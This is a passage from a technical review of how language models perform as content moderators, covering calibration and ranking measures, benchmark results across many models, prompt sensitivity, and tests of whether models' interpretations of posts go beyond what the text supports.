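The **Brier score**, which needs no bins, is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting their real belief. The score combines calibration with the ability to tell right verdicts from wrong ones.

Two other measures look only at that ability:

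- **AUROC** is the chance that a correct verdict picked at random has higher confidence than a wrong one picked at random, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 means the confidence scores are no help, and 1.0 means that every correct verdict outranks every wrong one.
- **AURC** is the area under the risk-coverage curve. To draw the curve, keep only the most confident share of the verdicts and record the error rate on them, which is the selective risk. Repeat this for every share from almost nothing to everything. AURC is the average of these error rates, so lower is better.

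In the example, the model's error rate is 25% on the 60 most confident posts and 29% on all 100, so sending the other 40 to people would only slightly lower the error rate on the posts the model still judges. The table compares that model with one that gives the same verdicts but assigns every post a confidence of 0.71.

| Measure | Example model | Always 0.71 |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.14 | 0 |
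| Brier score | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| AUROC | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| AURC | 0.26 | 0.29 |

The constant score has a lower calibration error and even a lower Brier score, but it can't be used to identify which verdicts are wrong. Anyone who reports only calibration error would still prefer it.

A more accurate model gets a lower AURC even if its confidence scores are useless, so AURC is best for comparing different scores from one model. Scores with few distinct values can also distort comparisons. Merdjanovska and colleagues drew a similar curve for five methods, and sampling agreement ranked first when they joined the points with straight lines but last when they used steps. Sampling agreement produces few distinct values, and the straight lines included thresholds between those values that it could not provide.

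### Early evidence of scores that barely move

In an early study, *Don't Go To Extremes*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) measured all three scores on implicit hate speech, which conveys hatred without openly hateful words. They tested Llama-2-7B, Mixtral-8x7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, all long since superseded, on three collections of statements. To measure sampling agreement, they varied the prompt or its examples between runs.

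Each kind of score stayed in much the same range whether the statements were easy or hard. A method therefore looked well calibrated when the model's accuracy happened to fall in that range. The results for Llama-2-7B show the effect:

| Score | Usual range | Calibration error on SBIC (77% correct) | Calibration error on ToxiGen (92% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.7–0.8 | 0.057 | 0.181 |
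| Sampling agreement | Above 0.9 | 0.103 | 0.029 |
| Token confidence | Above 0.9 | 0.094 | 0.041 |

Stated confidence looks best calibrated on SBIC, the harder collection, and worst on the easier one, because it stayed low while accuracy rose. Mixtral's token confidence was mostly between 0.5 and 0.7, close to its 61% accuracy on SBIC.

The prompt may have caused part of this clustering. It contained six worked examples, with stated confidences of 60%, 70%, 90%, 70%, 60% and 90%, which average 73%. Llama-2-7B's own stated confidence clustered close to that average, so the model may have copied the examples. Copying would not explain the narrow ranges of the other two scores.

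Zhang and colleagues also found that token confidence ranked errors best for every model and collection. Its AUROC ranged from about 0.64 on the hardest statements to 0.96 on the easiest.

Reasoning models seem to have improved on this. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, which did not test moderation, measured the correlation between models' stated confidence and their actual chance of being right. The correlation averaged 0.94 for five reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, and 0.48 for the other models. Even so, the paper concludes that stated confidence varied too little with the difficulty of the task.

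### Ten models on the same items

Hu's benchmark Safety-Flag reports these measures together for moderation. It draws 198 to 200 items from each of seven public benchmarks, about 1,400 in all. The items include exchanges with chatbots, prompts written to get round a chatbot's safeguards, descriptions of immoral acts and statements about social groups. About half are harmful, so a model that flagged everything would be right only about half the time. Six general-purpose models and four guard models judged the items.

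To check the labels, Hu had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabel 150 items under the released policy. Their labels agreed closely with the benchmark's, with kappas of 0.89 and 0.87.

The results for the general-purpose models were:

| Model | False alarm rate | Miss rate | Calibration error, token | Calibration error, stated | AURC, token | AURC, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 9% | 0.126 | 0.088 | 0.048 | 0.067 |
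| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% | 0.168 | 0.105 | 0.082 | 0.097 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 26% | 0.195 | 0.086 | 0.096 | 0.102 |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 10% | 0.197 | 0.166 | 0.137 | 0.152 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 0.127 | 0.040 | 0.246 | 0.305 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 0.368 | 0.189 | 0.300 | 0.329 |

Calibration error alone is not enough to rank models as moderators. OLMo-2-7B has nearly the lowest calibration error by token confidence and by far the lowest by stated confidence, but it misses 54% of harmful items.

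Llama-3.1-8B fails in the opposite direction, with a calibration error by token confidence of 0.03 on harmful items and 0.73 on harmless ones. It flagged nearly everything as harmful, so it was right on 92% of the harmful items and only 15% of the harmless ones. Its average confidence was about 0.90, which happens to be close to its accuracy on harmful items, so the low error there doesn't show that its confidence tracks its accuracy.

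Part of Llama's behaviour comes from the format of the question. In the standard prompt, "A" meant "flag". When Hu swapped the letters, Llama's false alarm rate on XSTest, a set that includes harmless prompts with alarming words, fell from 97% to 33%. On the descriptions of immoral acts, the swap raised the share of harmless items that OLMo flagged from 3% to 73%. Llama apparently favours "A" and OLMo favours "B", whatever the letters stand for. Hu treats the bias as a problem for OLMo and Gemma, whose errors changed direction in four of their six comparisons, but the drop in Llama's false alarms is just as striking. The 85% describes Llama under one prompt, and a platform should try both letter orders before attributing error rates to the model.

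### Guard models against general-purpose models

For the comparison with guard models, Hu left out the benchmark of immoral acts, because guard models do not claim to judge those.

| Model | False alarm rate | Miss rate | Calibration error | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the six general-purpose models | 32.9% | 18.2% | 0.205 | 0.140 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.155 | 0.094 |
| WildGuard | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.092 | 0.069 |
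| ShieldGemma | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.178 | 0.174 |
| Aegis | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.076 | 0.083 |

All four guard models raise fewer false alarms and are better calibrated than the general-purpose average. Llama-3.1-8B inflates that average, but the other five general-purpose models still have a mean false alarm rate of about 23%, higher than any guard model's. But the guard models also miss more harm, especially ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four types of harm.

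WildGuard and Aegis have the best balance here, but their training data overlaps with the benchmarks of the same names. Without the overlapping benchmarks, the guard models' calibration error averages 0.13. Qwen2.5-32B's is about 0.14 on the same six benchmarks, and it misses fewer harmful items than any guard model. So the advantage of guard models over a good general-purpose model is smaller than it looks from the averages, and is mainly that they raise fewer false alarms.

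### Choosing between token and stated confidence

For all six general-purpose models in Hu's tests, stated confidence was better calibrated than token confidence, but token confidence was better at ranking errors. Sampling agreement was the worst at ranking errors for five of the models and practically tied for last on OLMo.

These results are compatible because calibration depends on the level of the scores and ranking depends on their order. A model that writes "8 out of 10" for nearly every post, and is right 80% of the time, has almost no calibration error, but its scores are no help in finding the 20% of verdicts that are wrong. Token confidence is poorly calibrated but more useful for ranking. Scores of 0.97 and 0.9999 may both be much too high, but the difference between them can still help separate a doubtful verdict from a safe one.

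The level of confidence is also easier to correct than the order. Hu rescaled token confidence with a single number per model, which reduced calibration error at least 2.8-fold and left the order unchanged. But if a model states the same confidence for most posts, rescaling cannot rank those posts. Token probabilities are therefore the better starting point when they are available and there are labelled posts to rescale them with. Stated confidence is the fallback, and it works better as a rough grade than as a probability.

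Token confidence also separates correct from incorrect judgements fairly well on material closer to what a platform handles. Bachar and colleagues measured its AUROC at 0.82 to 0.91 for seven models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini, on English texts from an OpenAI moderation dataset. On 1,500 short videos in twelve languages, the range for nine models was 0.62 to 0.85. Adding stated confidence to token confidence still helped, so teams that can collect both probably should.

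Token confidence does not always outperform stated confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that either score can be the well-calibrated one. For Qwen3-32B in Merdjanovska's comparison, stated confidence had the higher AUROC (0.66 against 0.62), while token confidence did slightly better on the accuracy curve.

Kim and Kang's results explain some of these conflicts. In their tests, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.70. Token confidence had 0.57 when they measured it after a bare question and 0.76 when they measured it after the prompt that had produced the answer. Token confidence therefore ranks answers as well as it is thought to only if the tester measures it under the prompt in actual use.

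### How the labelling prompt changes the result

Prompts change the verdicts as well as the scores. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech, using twelve versions of the task and running each three times. The versions shared the same definitions but differed in whether the model answered both questions together, in which order it answered them, whether it saw tweets one at a time or in groups of six, and whether it had to state its confidence.

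Across all combinations of model and prompt version, the share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%. Repeated runs of one version agreed closely, with a median kappa of 0.91, but agreement between versions was lower, at 0.76. Agreement among repeated runs of a single prompt therefore overstates how stable a label is. Human labellers are also sensitive to differences between versions, but less so. In a comparable set of versions, the estimated amount of offensive language varied 1.4 times as much for the models as for people, and the estimated amount of hate speech 1.9 times as much.

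Asking models for their confidence changed their labels, raising the share of tweets labelled offensive by 2.3 percentage points and lowering the share labelled as hate speech by 1.0. Showing six tweets at once lowered the average stated confidence in offensive-language labels by 6.6 points. It also increased hate-speech labels in three models and reduced them in four, so no standard correction is available.

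Reiter and colleagues then asked what stated confidence actually predicts. They computed its calibration error four times, each time with a different idea of what counts as a match:

| Match with | All models, offensive language | All models, hate speech | GPT-5.4, offensive language | GPT-5.4, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another run of the same version | 0.074 | 0.096 | 0.052 | 0.034 |
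| The same model under another version | 0.050 | 0.059 | 0.021 | 0.007 |
| One human labeller | 0.218 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.175 |
| The human majority | 0.160 | 0.111 | not given | not given |

Models' stated confidence predicted quite well whether they would repeat a label, but much less well whether a person would agree with it. GPT-5.4's average confidence in its hate-speech labels was 94%, which roughly matched how often it repeated them but was far higher than how often an individual reader agreed with them.

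Reiter and colleagues warn that filtering out low-confidence labels can't replace a comparison of prompts. They are right about estimating how much hate speech a stream contains, but their figures suggest that confidence can help find doubtful posts. GPT-5.4's average confidence on a tweet distinguished tweets whose label changed between versions from those whose label stayed the same, with an AUROC of 0.93.

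### What balanced tests of small models can't show

The general-purpose models in Hu's main comparison are small, and all the items are in English. Many of the items are prompts to chatbots, such as requests for instructions on how to do harm. These differ in form and purpose from social posts, such as a neighbour's ominous hint about "them".

The equal split between harmful and harmless items also affects calibration. Hu's figures imply that OLMo-2-7B was right on 90% of harmless items, with an average confidence of roughly 0.84. If 2% of a platform's posts were harmful, it would be right about 89% of the time at about the same confidence, so it would be slightly underconfident in use despite being overconfident in the test. Llama-3.1-8B, under the original prompt, would be right about 17% of the time on the same posts, with confidence near 0.90. These estimates are rough because real posts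 differ from test items in other ways too, but calibration measured on a balanced set does not carry over to a platform's own posts.

### Results for the strongest models of 2026

Calibration tests of moderation have not kept up with the strongest models. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) tested GPT-5.1 on representative samples of posts in several languages, but collected only its labels, which can be used to measure accuracy but not calibration. Hu's study used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 only to check its labels. The best evidence on recent models comes from other tasks.

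ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, a quarter of them about facts that nobody could work out, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, at 0.103, close to the 0.105 of the one human volunteer. Guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25% would score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which is newer than several models that beat it. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, so the overconfidence that Hu found in every small model is not a fixed property of language models.

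In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) used a task closer to judging a post's author. Three people aged 17, 28 and 45 each wrote a few sentences about happiness, and six models had to match the texts to the writers' ages and genders. The texts were misleading because the 17-year-old wrote the most formal one and the 45-year-old the most casual. Random matching would be right a third of the time.

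| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% |

Across four versions of the task, GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence had no detectable correlation with whether it was right, even though the model looks almost perfectly calibrated. For Gemini, Grok and GPT-4o, confidence was on average higher when the answer was wrong. Lee's figures show that such failures occur in current models, but not how common they are, because the more than a thousand sessions used only three texts and so repeated the same few judgements.

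*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports a larger gap between confidence and accuracy for the same GPT model, GPT-5.6 Sol. When the model answered questions as an agent, nearly all its answers fell in the top confidence range, where its stated confidence was about 98% and its accuracy about 82%. Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find. Because GPT-5.6 Sol's gap was one point on one task and 16 on another, its calibration figures depend on the task as much as on the model, and neither can replace a test on posts.

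A team can make such a test reusable by following Kim and Kang's advice to report the full prompt, the exact point at which it read the token probabilities, the rule for counting an answer as correct, and the choice of bins. Kim and Kang also ask for a ranking measure alongside the calibration error, and an interval around any difference between two scores. For moderation, Hu's results are a reason to report the false alarm and miss rates and the order of the answer letters as well.

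## Testing whether an interpretation goes beyond the text

A well-calibrated model can still justify every verdict with a motive that nothing in the post supports. To catch this, testers have to compare the explanation with the post, and then change the post or the prompt to see what the interpretation depends on.

### A claim-by-claim test

1. **Choose posts that support several readings.** Yuan and colleagues accepted a situation only if it had several plausible interpretations, nobody could verify the person's intention, and the interpretations led to different conclusions or actions. Fong and colleagues also required each reading to fit without an elaborate backstory. Add some posts with only one reasonable reading, or a model could get a perfect score by calling everything unclear.

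2. **Collect the model's explanation.** Use the system's normal prompt and don't mention ambiguity.

3. **Split the explanation into separate claims.** "Immigrants are ruining the street" makes two claims, one about who "they" are and one about what they are doing. Finish this step before the marking starts, so that everyone marks the same claims.

4. **Mark each claim** against the post and any context the model had:
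   - **Stated:** the author wrote it, in these or equivalent words.
   - **Supported:** the author did not write it, but the post favours it over its rivals. The marker should name the words that do so.
   - **Merely possible:** it fits the post, but at least one rival fits about as well.
   - **Contradicted:** something in the post or its context rules it out.

5. **Record how firmly the model made the claim, and whether the verdict depends on it.** A merely possible claim is not an error if the model presents it as one of several possibilities.

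Suppose a model flags the invented post from earlier, "They're moving in on our street again. We all know what happens next," as hateful and explains: "Immigrants are moving in on the author's street for the first time. The author expects trouble, assumes the neighbours agree, and wants them to drive the newcomers out."

| Claim | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Someone is moving in on the author's street | Stated | The first sentence, almost word for word |
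| They are immigrants | Merely possible | Developers, a gang or gulls fit as well |
| This is the first time | Contradicted | "Again" |
| The author expects trouble | Supported | "Moving in on" usually describes a threat; only the reading as a quotation counts against it |
| The author assumes the neighbours agree | Supported | "We all know", with the same exception |
| The author wants the neighbours to drive them out | Merely possible | The post asks for nothing, and people can expect an event without wanting it |

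The verdict depends on who "they" are, because a rule against attacking people for their origin does not apply if "they" are gulls or property developers. The post does not specify this, so the explanation does not justify the verdict, even if "they" later turn out to be immigrants. The mistake about "the first time" is more obvious but matters less, because the verdict does not depend on it.

The proportion of claims that fail can therefore be misleading. Three of the six claims fail here, but if the model had added three more claims that restated the post, only a third would have failed. A better measure is the share of explanations in which the verdict depends on a claim that is merely possible or contradicted.

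The hardest distinction is between "supported" and "merely possible". If most posts with this wording were about immigrants, some markers would count that as support. But how people usually use the wording is weak evidence of what one author meant, so for enforcement it is safer to accept only evidence from the post and its context. The team should choose a rule before marking starts.

Even a coarser version of the test is difficult for trained people. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation* (2026), three graduate students checked 359 claims that Llama 3.1 70B had made about patients from transcripts. They judged whether the patient had mentioned each point directly, the model had inferred it, or it had no support. Their agreement on whether claims were supported or unsupported was 0.42 by Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 at chance and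 1 at perfect agreement. Their agreement on whether the model's inference was correct was 0.58. The researchers dropped a question about whether the model had over- or underestimated the severity of symptoms, because agreement was close to chance. The four marks proposed here require a finer distinction, so agreement on them could well be lower.

Asking markers to point to the exact words behind each claim makes their decisions easier to check. *A Gold Standard Dataset and Evaluation Framework for Depression Detection and Explanation* (2025) similarly evaluates models' explanations of posts about depression by text span and symptom. But a real passage may not support the conclusion drawn from it. *Seeing Is Not Knowing* (2026) used ten reasoning models to predict 80 adolescents' answers to psychological questionnaires from Instagram messages the adolescents had donated. The models often took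 night-time messages as evidence of distress over sleep, and kind words from others as evidence that the person felt supported, though these messages did not show how the person felt.

### Swapping the group

A claim-by-claim test can show that a motive lacks support in the text, but not where the model got it. One way to find out is to change only the group that a post names. If the model attributes a hostile motive to "The refugees are moving in on our street again" and a weary one to "The students are moving in on our street again", the difference comes from the group's name.

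Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, ran this test in September on four fast models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. They took 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a public test set, and filled each with seven groups in turn: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences, was above 95% for all four models.

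Wang and Song calculated a group's excess miss rate by scoring each hateful template 1 if the model missed that group's version and 0 if it caught it, then subtracting the average score of the other six groups on the same template. If a model missed the version about women and one other group's version, the excess for women on that template would be 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. Averaged over all 325 hateful templates, the excess for women was 8.3 percentage points for Hy4 and 4.4 for DeepSeek.

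The models' reasons changed along with their verdicts. Hy4 called "I really can't stand women like you" personal dislike of an individual, but called the same sentence about trans people an attack on a group. Of the 30 templates that Hy4 missed for women, 22 showed this contrast. Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, reduced Hy4's excess only to 6.7 points, and that reduction could be due to chance.

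The swap shows that the interpretation depends on the group, but not which interpretation is right. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to someone, whereas "that trans person" draws attention to the group. A threat to murder "that woman" may therefore be personal, and the models may be overinterpreting the other versions when they infer hatred of a group. That explanation does not work for "Women are just so sickening", which is about women in general and which Hy4 also missed. Wang and Song also used keyword patterns to classify the models' stated reasons, which may not be what produced the verdicts.

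A test that swaps one group for another needs sentences that are otherwise identical. Across all of HateCheck's harmless sentences, GLM's false alarm rate was 10.4% for those about Black people and at most 3.6% for those about any other group. The excess for Black people shrank to 3.6 points on the templates shared across groups. Eight of GLM's 13 false alarms involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups.

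Real posts aren't templates, so someone has to write the swapped versions. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) tried two methods with a language model, either letting it choose the replacement group or making it choose from a fixed list. A fixed list is easier to audit, but people should still remove versions that no longer make sense.

Testers can also vary the speaker. *Who Speaks Matters* (2024) reports that explicit and implicit markers of a speaker's ethnicity changed four models' hate-speech verdicts. Such a change can be correct, since the meaning of a slur can depend on who says it.

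### Changing or deleting words

Deleting one word or phrase at a time shows which ones the verdict depends on. If a model still labels the street post a threat without "We all know what happens next", its verdict depends on "they" and "our street". Deletion often leaves an odd fragment, which may itself affect the verdict, so replacing a word is usually a better test.

*"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) replaced words in comments to explain why Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged so many harmless news comments. Haiku flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments that didn't contain "you" or a related word, but 51% of those with four or more such words. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. Haiku called a recommendation to read an "awesome article" toxic when it was addressed to "you", but not when "they" replaced "you".

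The main experiment replaced "you" with "they" in clearly harmless replies at least two levels deep in a thread. Haiku's flag rate fell from 28.4% to 19.5%, and Sonnet's from 33.6% to 21.9%. Changing "they" to "you" in other comments raised Haiku's rate from 9.8% to 14.6%. To check that clumsy edits hadn't caused these changes, Yue also had Sonnet paraphrase comments smoothly. Haiku flagged 26.7% of the paraphrases that kept "you" and 18.1% of those in the third person.

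This is strong evidence that the word itself affects the verdict. The word may deserve some weight, because an insult to someone's face can be worse than a remark about an absent person. But the effect looks like an error because human raters gave the word far less weight.

Testers can apply the same idea to a model's reasons. Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, had three Llama models and a small Ministral model list their reasons for calling a text toxic or harmless. If the verdict was "toxic", they showed the model one reason at a time and asked whether it was enough. If the verdict was "harmless", they removed one reason at a time and asked whether the remaining reasons needed anything more. The original explanations looked plausible, but the models' later answers were often inconsistent with them.

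This method shows whether a model treats its reasons consistently, not whether the post supports them. It also assumes that any one reason for calling a text toxic should be enough. That seems wrong for veiled threats, where phrases that are harmless alone, such as "again" and "we all know", can be threatening in combination.

### Adding and withholding context

Context can turn a possible claim into a supported one, so a model should change its answer when the context settles the question. For the street post, a tester could compare four versions: the post alone, the post with a planning notice, the post with an earlier message about refugees, and the post with an irrelevant message about bin collections. The planning notice and the message about refugees should change the model's answer about who "they" are, but the message about bins should affect neither its answer nor its certainty.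 A model that answers "immigrants" every time is ignoring the context, and one that becomes more certain after the message about bins is treating irrelevant text as evidence.

*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) provides a large collection of posts that suits this test. The researchers had GPT-4o write a comment before and after each of 2,520 posts about eight social groups, in a harmful version and a benign version. People rated the posts with and without the added comments. When context changed a label, the change was mostly from "harmless" to "toxic" for posts about Muslims, women and Black people, and mostly the reverse for the other five groups.

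Models did slightly worse on posts with added context than on the test set as a whole. OpenAI's o4-mini matched the labels of people from the group concerned on 69.7% of the whole set and 65.2% of the posts with context, and GPT-4o matched them on 67.9% and 64.2%. The whole set includes the posts with context, so these figures don't compare the same posts before and after context was added. A stricter test would take the posts on which people changed their minds and count how often the model changed its verdict in the same direction.

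More context does not necessarily correct a model's misreading. Yue found that Haiku reported more toxicity deeper in comment threads, where "you" is more common, but human raters did not. Among replies, Haiku's trend exceeded the raters' by 1.29 percentage points per level. When Haiku was also given the comment each reply answered, the gap grew to 1.59 points.

Testers often lack context about the speaker, but they can stipulate it. Chance and Chang used labels from annotators who answered a question that began "Suppose the author is in-group". A tester could put the same assumption in a model's prompt, and then the opposite one, to see whether the model's reading of a slur depends on who is speaking.

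### Asking for rival readings first

A model that gives one reading may be unable to produce others, or may produce them only when asked. A tester can distinguish these cases by asking for several readings, each with the words that support it, before asking for a verdict. If the model lists developers and gulls when asked this way but otherwise answers "immigrants", it can produce alternatives but does not use them unprompted.

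*Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) describes two ways to collect interpretations. One is to have the model list them in a single response, so that it can look for readings different from those it has already given. The other is to sample several independent answers without mentioning ambiguity, in the hope that different readings will appear. Repeated sampling shows which readings the model tends to produce unprompted, but it can miss others that the model could list if asked. If the model answers "immigrants" in all ten samples, that is no evidence that the post has only one reading.

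*The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, gives an example in which the prompt asks only what a remark means. One speaker promises a lot of backstory and the other replies, "Drop the lore man." "Drop" can mean either "share" or "leave out". DeepSeek R1 took the reply as a refusal and called the listener impatient. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took it as an invitation and called the listener friendly. The attitude each model attributed to the listener depended on how it read "drop".

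### How often models settle on one account

Yuan and colleagues gave three models 24 situations involving romance, teachers, work and friendship, with questions a worried person might ask, such as "What does that tell you?" and "Am I overthinking this?" The system prompt told the models that the situation was ambiguous. The first author then looked for three patterns in the 72 answers, and one answer could show more than one pattern.

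| Pattern | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative closure: the answer settles on one account of what happened or what someone meant | 29 | 40% |
| Advice that presupposes a particular reading | 63 | 87.5% |
| Hedged wording around a single favoured reading | 63 | 87.5% |

Yuan and colleagues use "interpretive closure" for any of the three. By their count, all but nine of the answers (87.5%) showed it.

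The 87.5% headline figure is much less reliable than it looks, partly because it includes advice. In one situation, a friend had not repaid a debt, perhaps because they forgot or perhaps deliberately. Gemini recommended "a direct, but gentle, conversation", which counted as closure. That advice makes sense on either reading, so it is weak evidence that the model had settled on one.

The published counts also conflict. Gemini gave such advice in all 24 of its answers and GPT-4o in 23, while Claude hedged around a single reading in 22. At least 69 answers showed one of the patterns, so at most three, not nine, kept the ambiguity open. The study reports no measure of agreement between coders, so we can't tell how many answers another person would have classified differently. But the raw answers and codes are public, so other researchers can check them.

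The 40% figure is a better estimate of how often these models committed to one explanation, although it depends on the same coder. In 20 of the 29 cases, the model developed the user's own suspicion, and in the other nine it replaced that suspicion with another explanation. Models developed the suspicion in 36% of answers to first-person accounts and 19% of answers to third-person accounts, and replaced it in 8% and 17% respectively. Either the point of view or the question may explain the difference, since one third-person prompt asked the more open "What might be going on?"

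### Certainty over four turns

MentalLoom, a test by Fong and colleagues, contains 604 first-person accounts. In one, a friend offers the narrator a concert ticket, smiles briefly and goes back to his phone. Eight open models, ranging from Mistral-7B to DeepSeek-V3.1, answered four requests about each account. None of the requests added any evidence.

The main measure is certainty-weighted interpretive valence, which combines how favourable the explanations are to the narrator with how firmly the model puts them:

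valence = (1/*N*) × Σ (*v* × *c*)

*N* is the number of explanations in an answer. For each explanation, *v* is 1 if it is favourable to the narrator, −1 if it is unfavourable and 0 if it is neutral. The weight *c* is 1/3 if the answer presents the explanation as possible, 2/3 if it presents it as likely or preferred, and 1 if it presents it as highly certain.

Suppose an answer says that a friend may have wanted to help the narrator, may have been annoyed with the narrator, or may have been tired. Its score is (1/3 − 1/3 + 0)/3 = 0. If the answer says only that the friend probably wanted to help, its score is 2/3, or 67%.

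These are the averages when the narrator disclosed no distress:

| Request | Valence | Possible | Likely | High certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List as many plausible explanations as you can | 3.8% | 93.6% | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| I keep replaying this; what do you think explains it? | 16.4% | 53.6% | 44.6% | 1.9% |
| I still feel unsettled; what do you think explains it? | 9.7% | 73.6% | 24.5% | 1.9% |
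| I need a clear answer; what do you think explains it? | 17.7% | 60.7% | 34.2% | 4.9% |

Most of the rise from 3.8% to 17.7% came at the second request, when the user stopped asking for a list and asked what the model thought. On average, high-certainty wording was equally rare at the start and end. But it rose from 2.5% to 18.3% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and from 7.2% to 14.4% for Nemotron-3-Super, while falling for the other six models.

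Roughly half of the rise in valence came from a shift towards favourable explanations rather than from greater certainty. Favourable explanations rose from 18% to 37% of the total, and unfavourable ones fell from 10% to 6%. If every explanation had kept the lowest certainty weight, valence would still have risen from about 3% to 10%. The formula also gives zero to a neutral explanation whatever its certainty, so a model's certainty that the friend was merely tired has no effect on valence.

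When the narrator first described symptoms of depression or social anxiety, valence ended higher, at 20.0% and 23.4%. Fong and colleagues also gave the models the last request with no earlier conversation. Answers after the full conversation were more certain and more favourable to the narrator, so the wording of the last request was not the only cause. The models may have treated repeated questions as a request for reassurance.

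MentalLoom also shows why checking whether an explanation is plausible isn't enough. At the first request, the judge rated 98.5% of explanations plausible and fewer than 1% implausible. A plausibility check would therefore pass explanations that contradict one another.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Yuan and colleagues report closure in 87.5% of answers, while Fong and colleagues report that about 94% of first explanations were presented only as possibilities. Most of the gap probably comes from the questions. Yuan and colleagues asked what a situation meant, and Fong and colleagues first asked for a list of explanations. When the user in Fong's study then asked what the model thought, the share of explanations that the model called likely or preferred rose from 2% to 45%. Asking for alternative explanations first therefore did not keep the models from favouring one later.

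The scoring widens the gap. Fong's rules count "She was distracted" as a possibility in a list of possibilities but as high certainty on its own, so asking for a list almost guarantees a low certainty score. Fong's team scored each explanation separately and left out advice, while Yuan's scored whole answers, including advice. The two teams also tested different models.

A test should therefore use the question that the system will face in practice. A moderation prompt that demands a verdict and a reason is closer to Yuan's questions than to a request for a list, so platforms can take little reassurance from MentalLoom's low initial certainty. The prompt for a list is still a useful comparison, because it shows whether the model can identify the alternatives. Each test should start in a new conversation unless the aim is to measure the effect of earlier turns. Testers should also score the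 action separately from the wording, because a decision to remove a post relies on a particular reading even if the explanation is full of "may" and "might".

### Who judges the judge

Human markers are the natural judges of whether words support a claim, but they can disagree considerably, as the study of PTSD transcripts shows. At least two people should mark a sample independently, and the report should give their agreement on each boundary, especially the one between "supported" and "merely possible". If they cannot agree on a claim, it should count as disputed, not as an error by the model.

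A second language model can judge far more answers than people can. Fong and colleagues used GLM-5.3-Flash, and two psychologists checked a sample of 40 answers for each of the three conditions (no disclosure, depression and social anxiety). The model's labels agreed well with the psychologists' on categories such as plausibility and valence, with a kappa of 0.82. On numerical labels, which include the three-step certainty scale, they differed by 0.21 on average. If every difference were one step, about one label in five would differ, which is a lot when only 5% of explanations have the top label. The small changes in high-certainty wording are therefore less reliable than the large shift from "possible" to "likely".

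A judge can also share the errors of the model it is judging. GLM-5.3-Flash, one of the models Wang and Song tested, dismissed "So sick of being around women like you" as frustration with an individual, but treated the version about trans people as hostility to the group. As a judge, it might well accept the same reasoning from another model. A judge from a different developer may help, but Hy4 and DeepSeek made similar errors.

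Planting claims is a more direct check. A tester could add "the author is elderly" and "this has never happened before" to explanations of the street post, then count how often the judge marks the first as unsupported and the second as contradicted. The tester should also add some well-supported claims, to catch a judge that rejects everything.

Hedged explanations are particularly hard for any judge to assess. An explanation might read, "It is impossible to be sure, but the author may be uneasy about immigrants, which could suggest some prejudice." It contains four hedges but offers only one reading. Fong's instructions solve part of the problem with a rule that a general disclaimer does not cancel an emphatic claim elsewhere in the answer. But the claim in this example is not emphatic, so the rule does not address the lack of alternative readings.

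It helps to remove the hedges from an explanation and count the readings that remain. Evaluators can also test the judge by giving it each explanation with and without its hedges. The score for how firmly the model made the claim should change, but the score for whether the post supports the claim should stay the same. If the support score changes, the judge is responding to tone instead of evidence.

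## Why models read too much into a post

Most experiments on the causes of overinterpretation count false alarms, because they are easier to score than unsupported claims about an author. But a broad rule or a low threshold can also cause false alarms. The most informative experiments are therefore those that edit the post or the prompt, such as the group and pronoun swaps described earlier.

### Sensitive groups and topics

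Some groups and subjects appear often in hateful text, so a model may learn to react to the mere mention of them. The early evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who tested models that are now long out of date. The news item "vandals target black women Maryland home" is typical of the harmless statements that those models mistook for hate speech. It has no abusive words, and the people it names are the victims.

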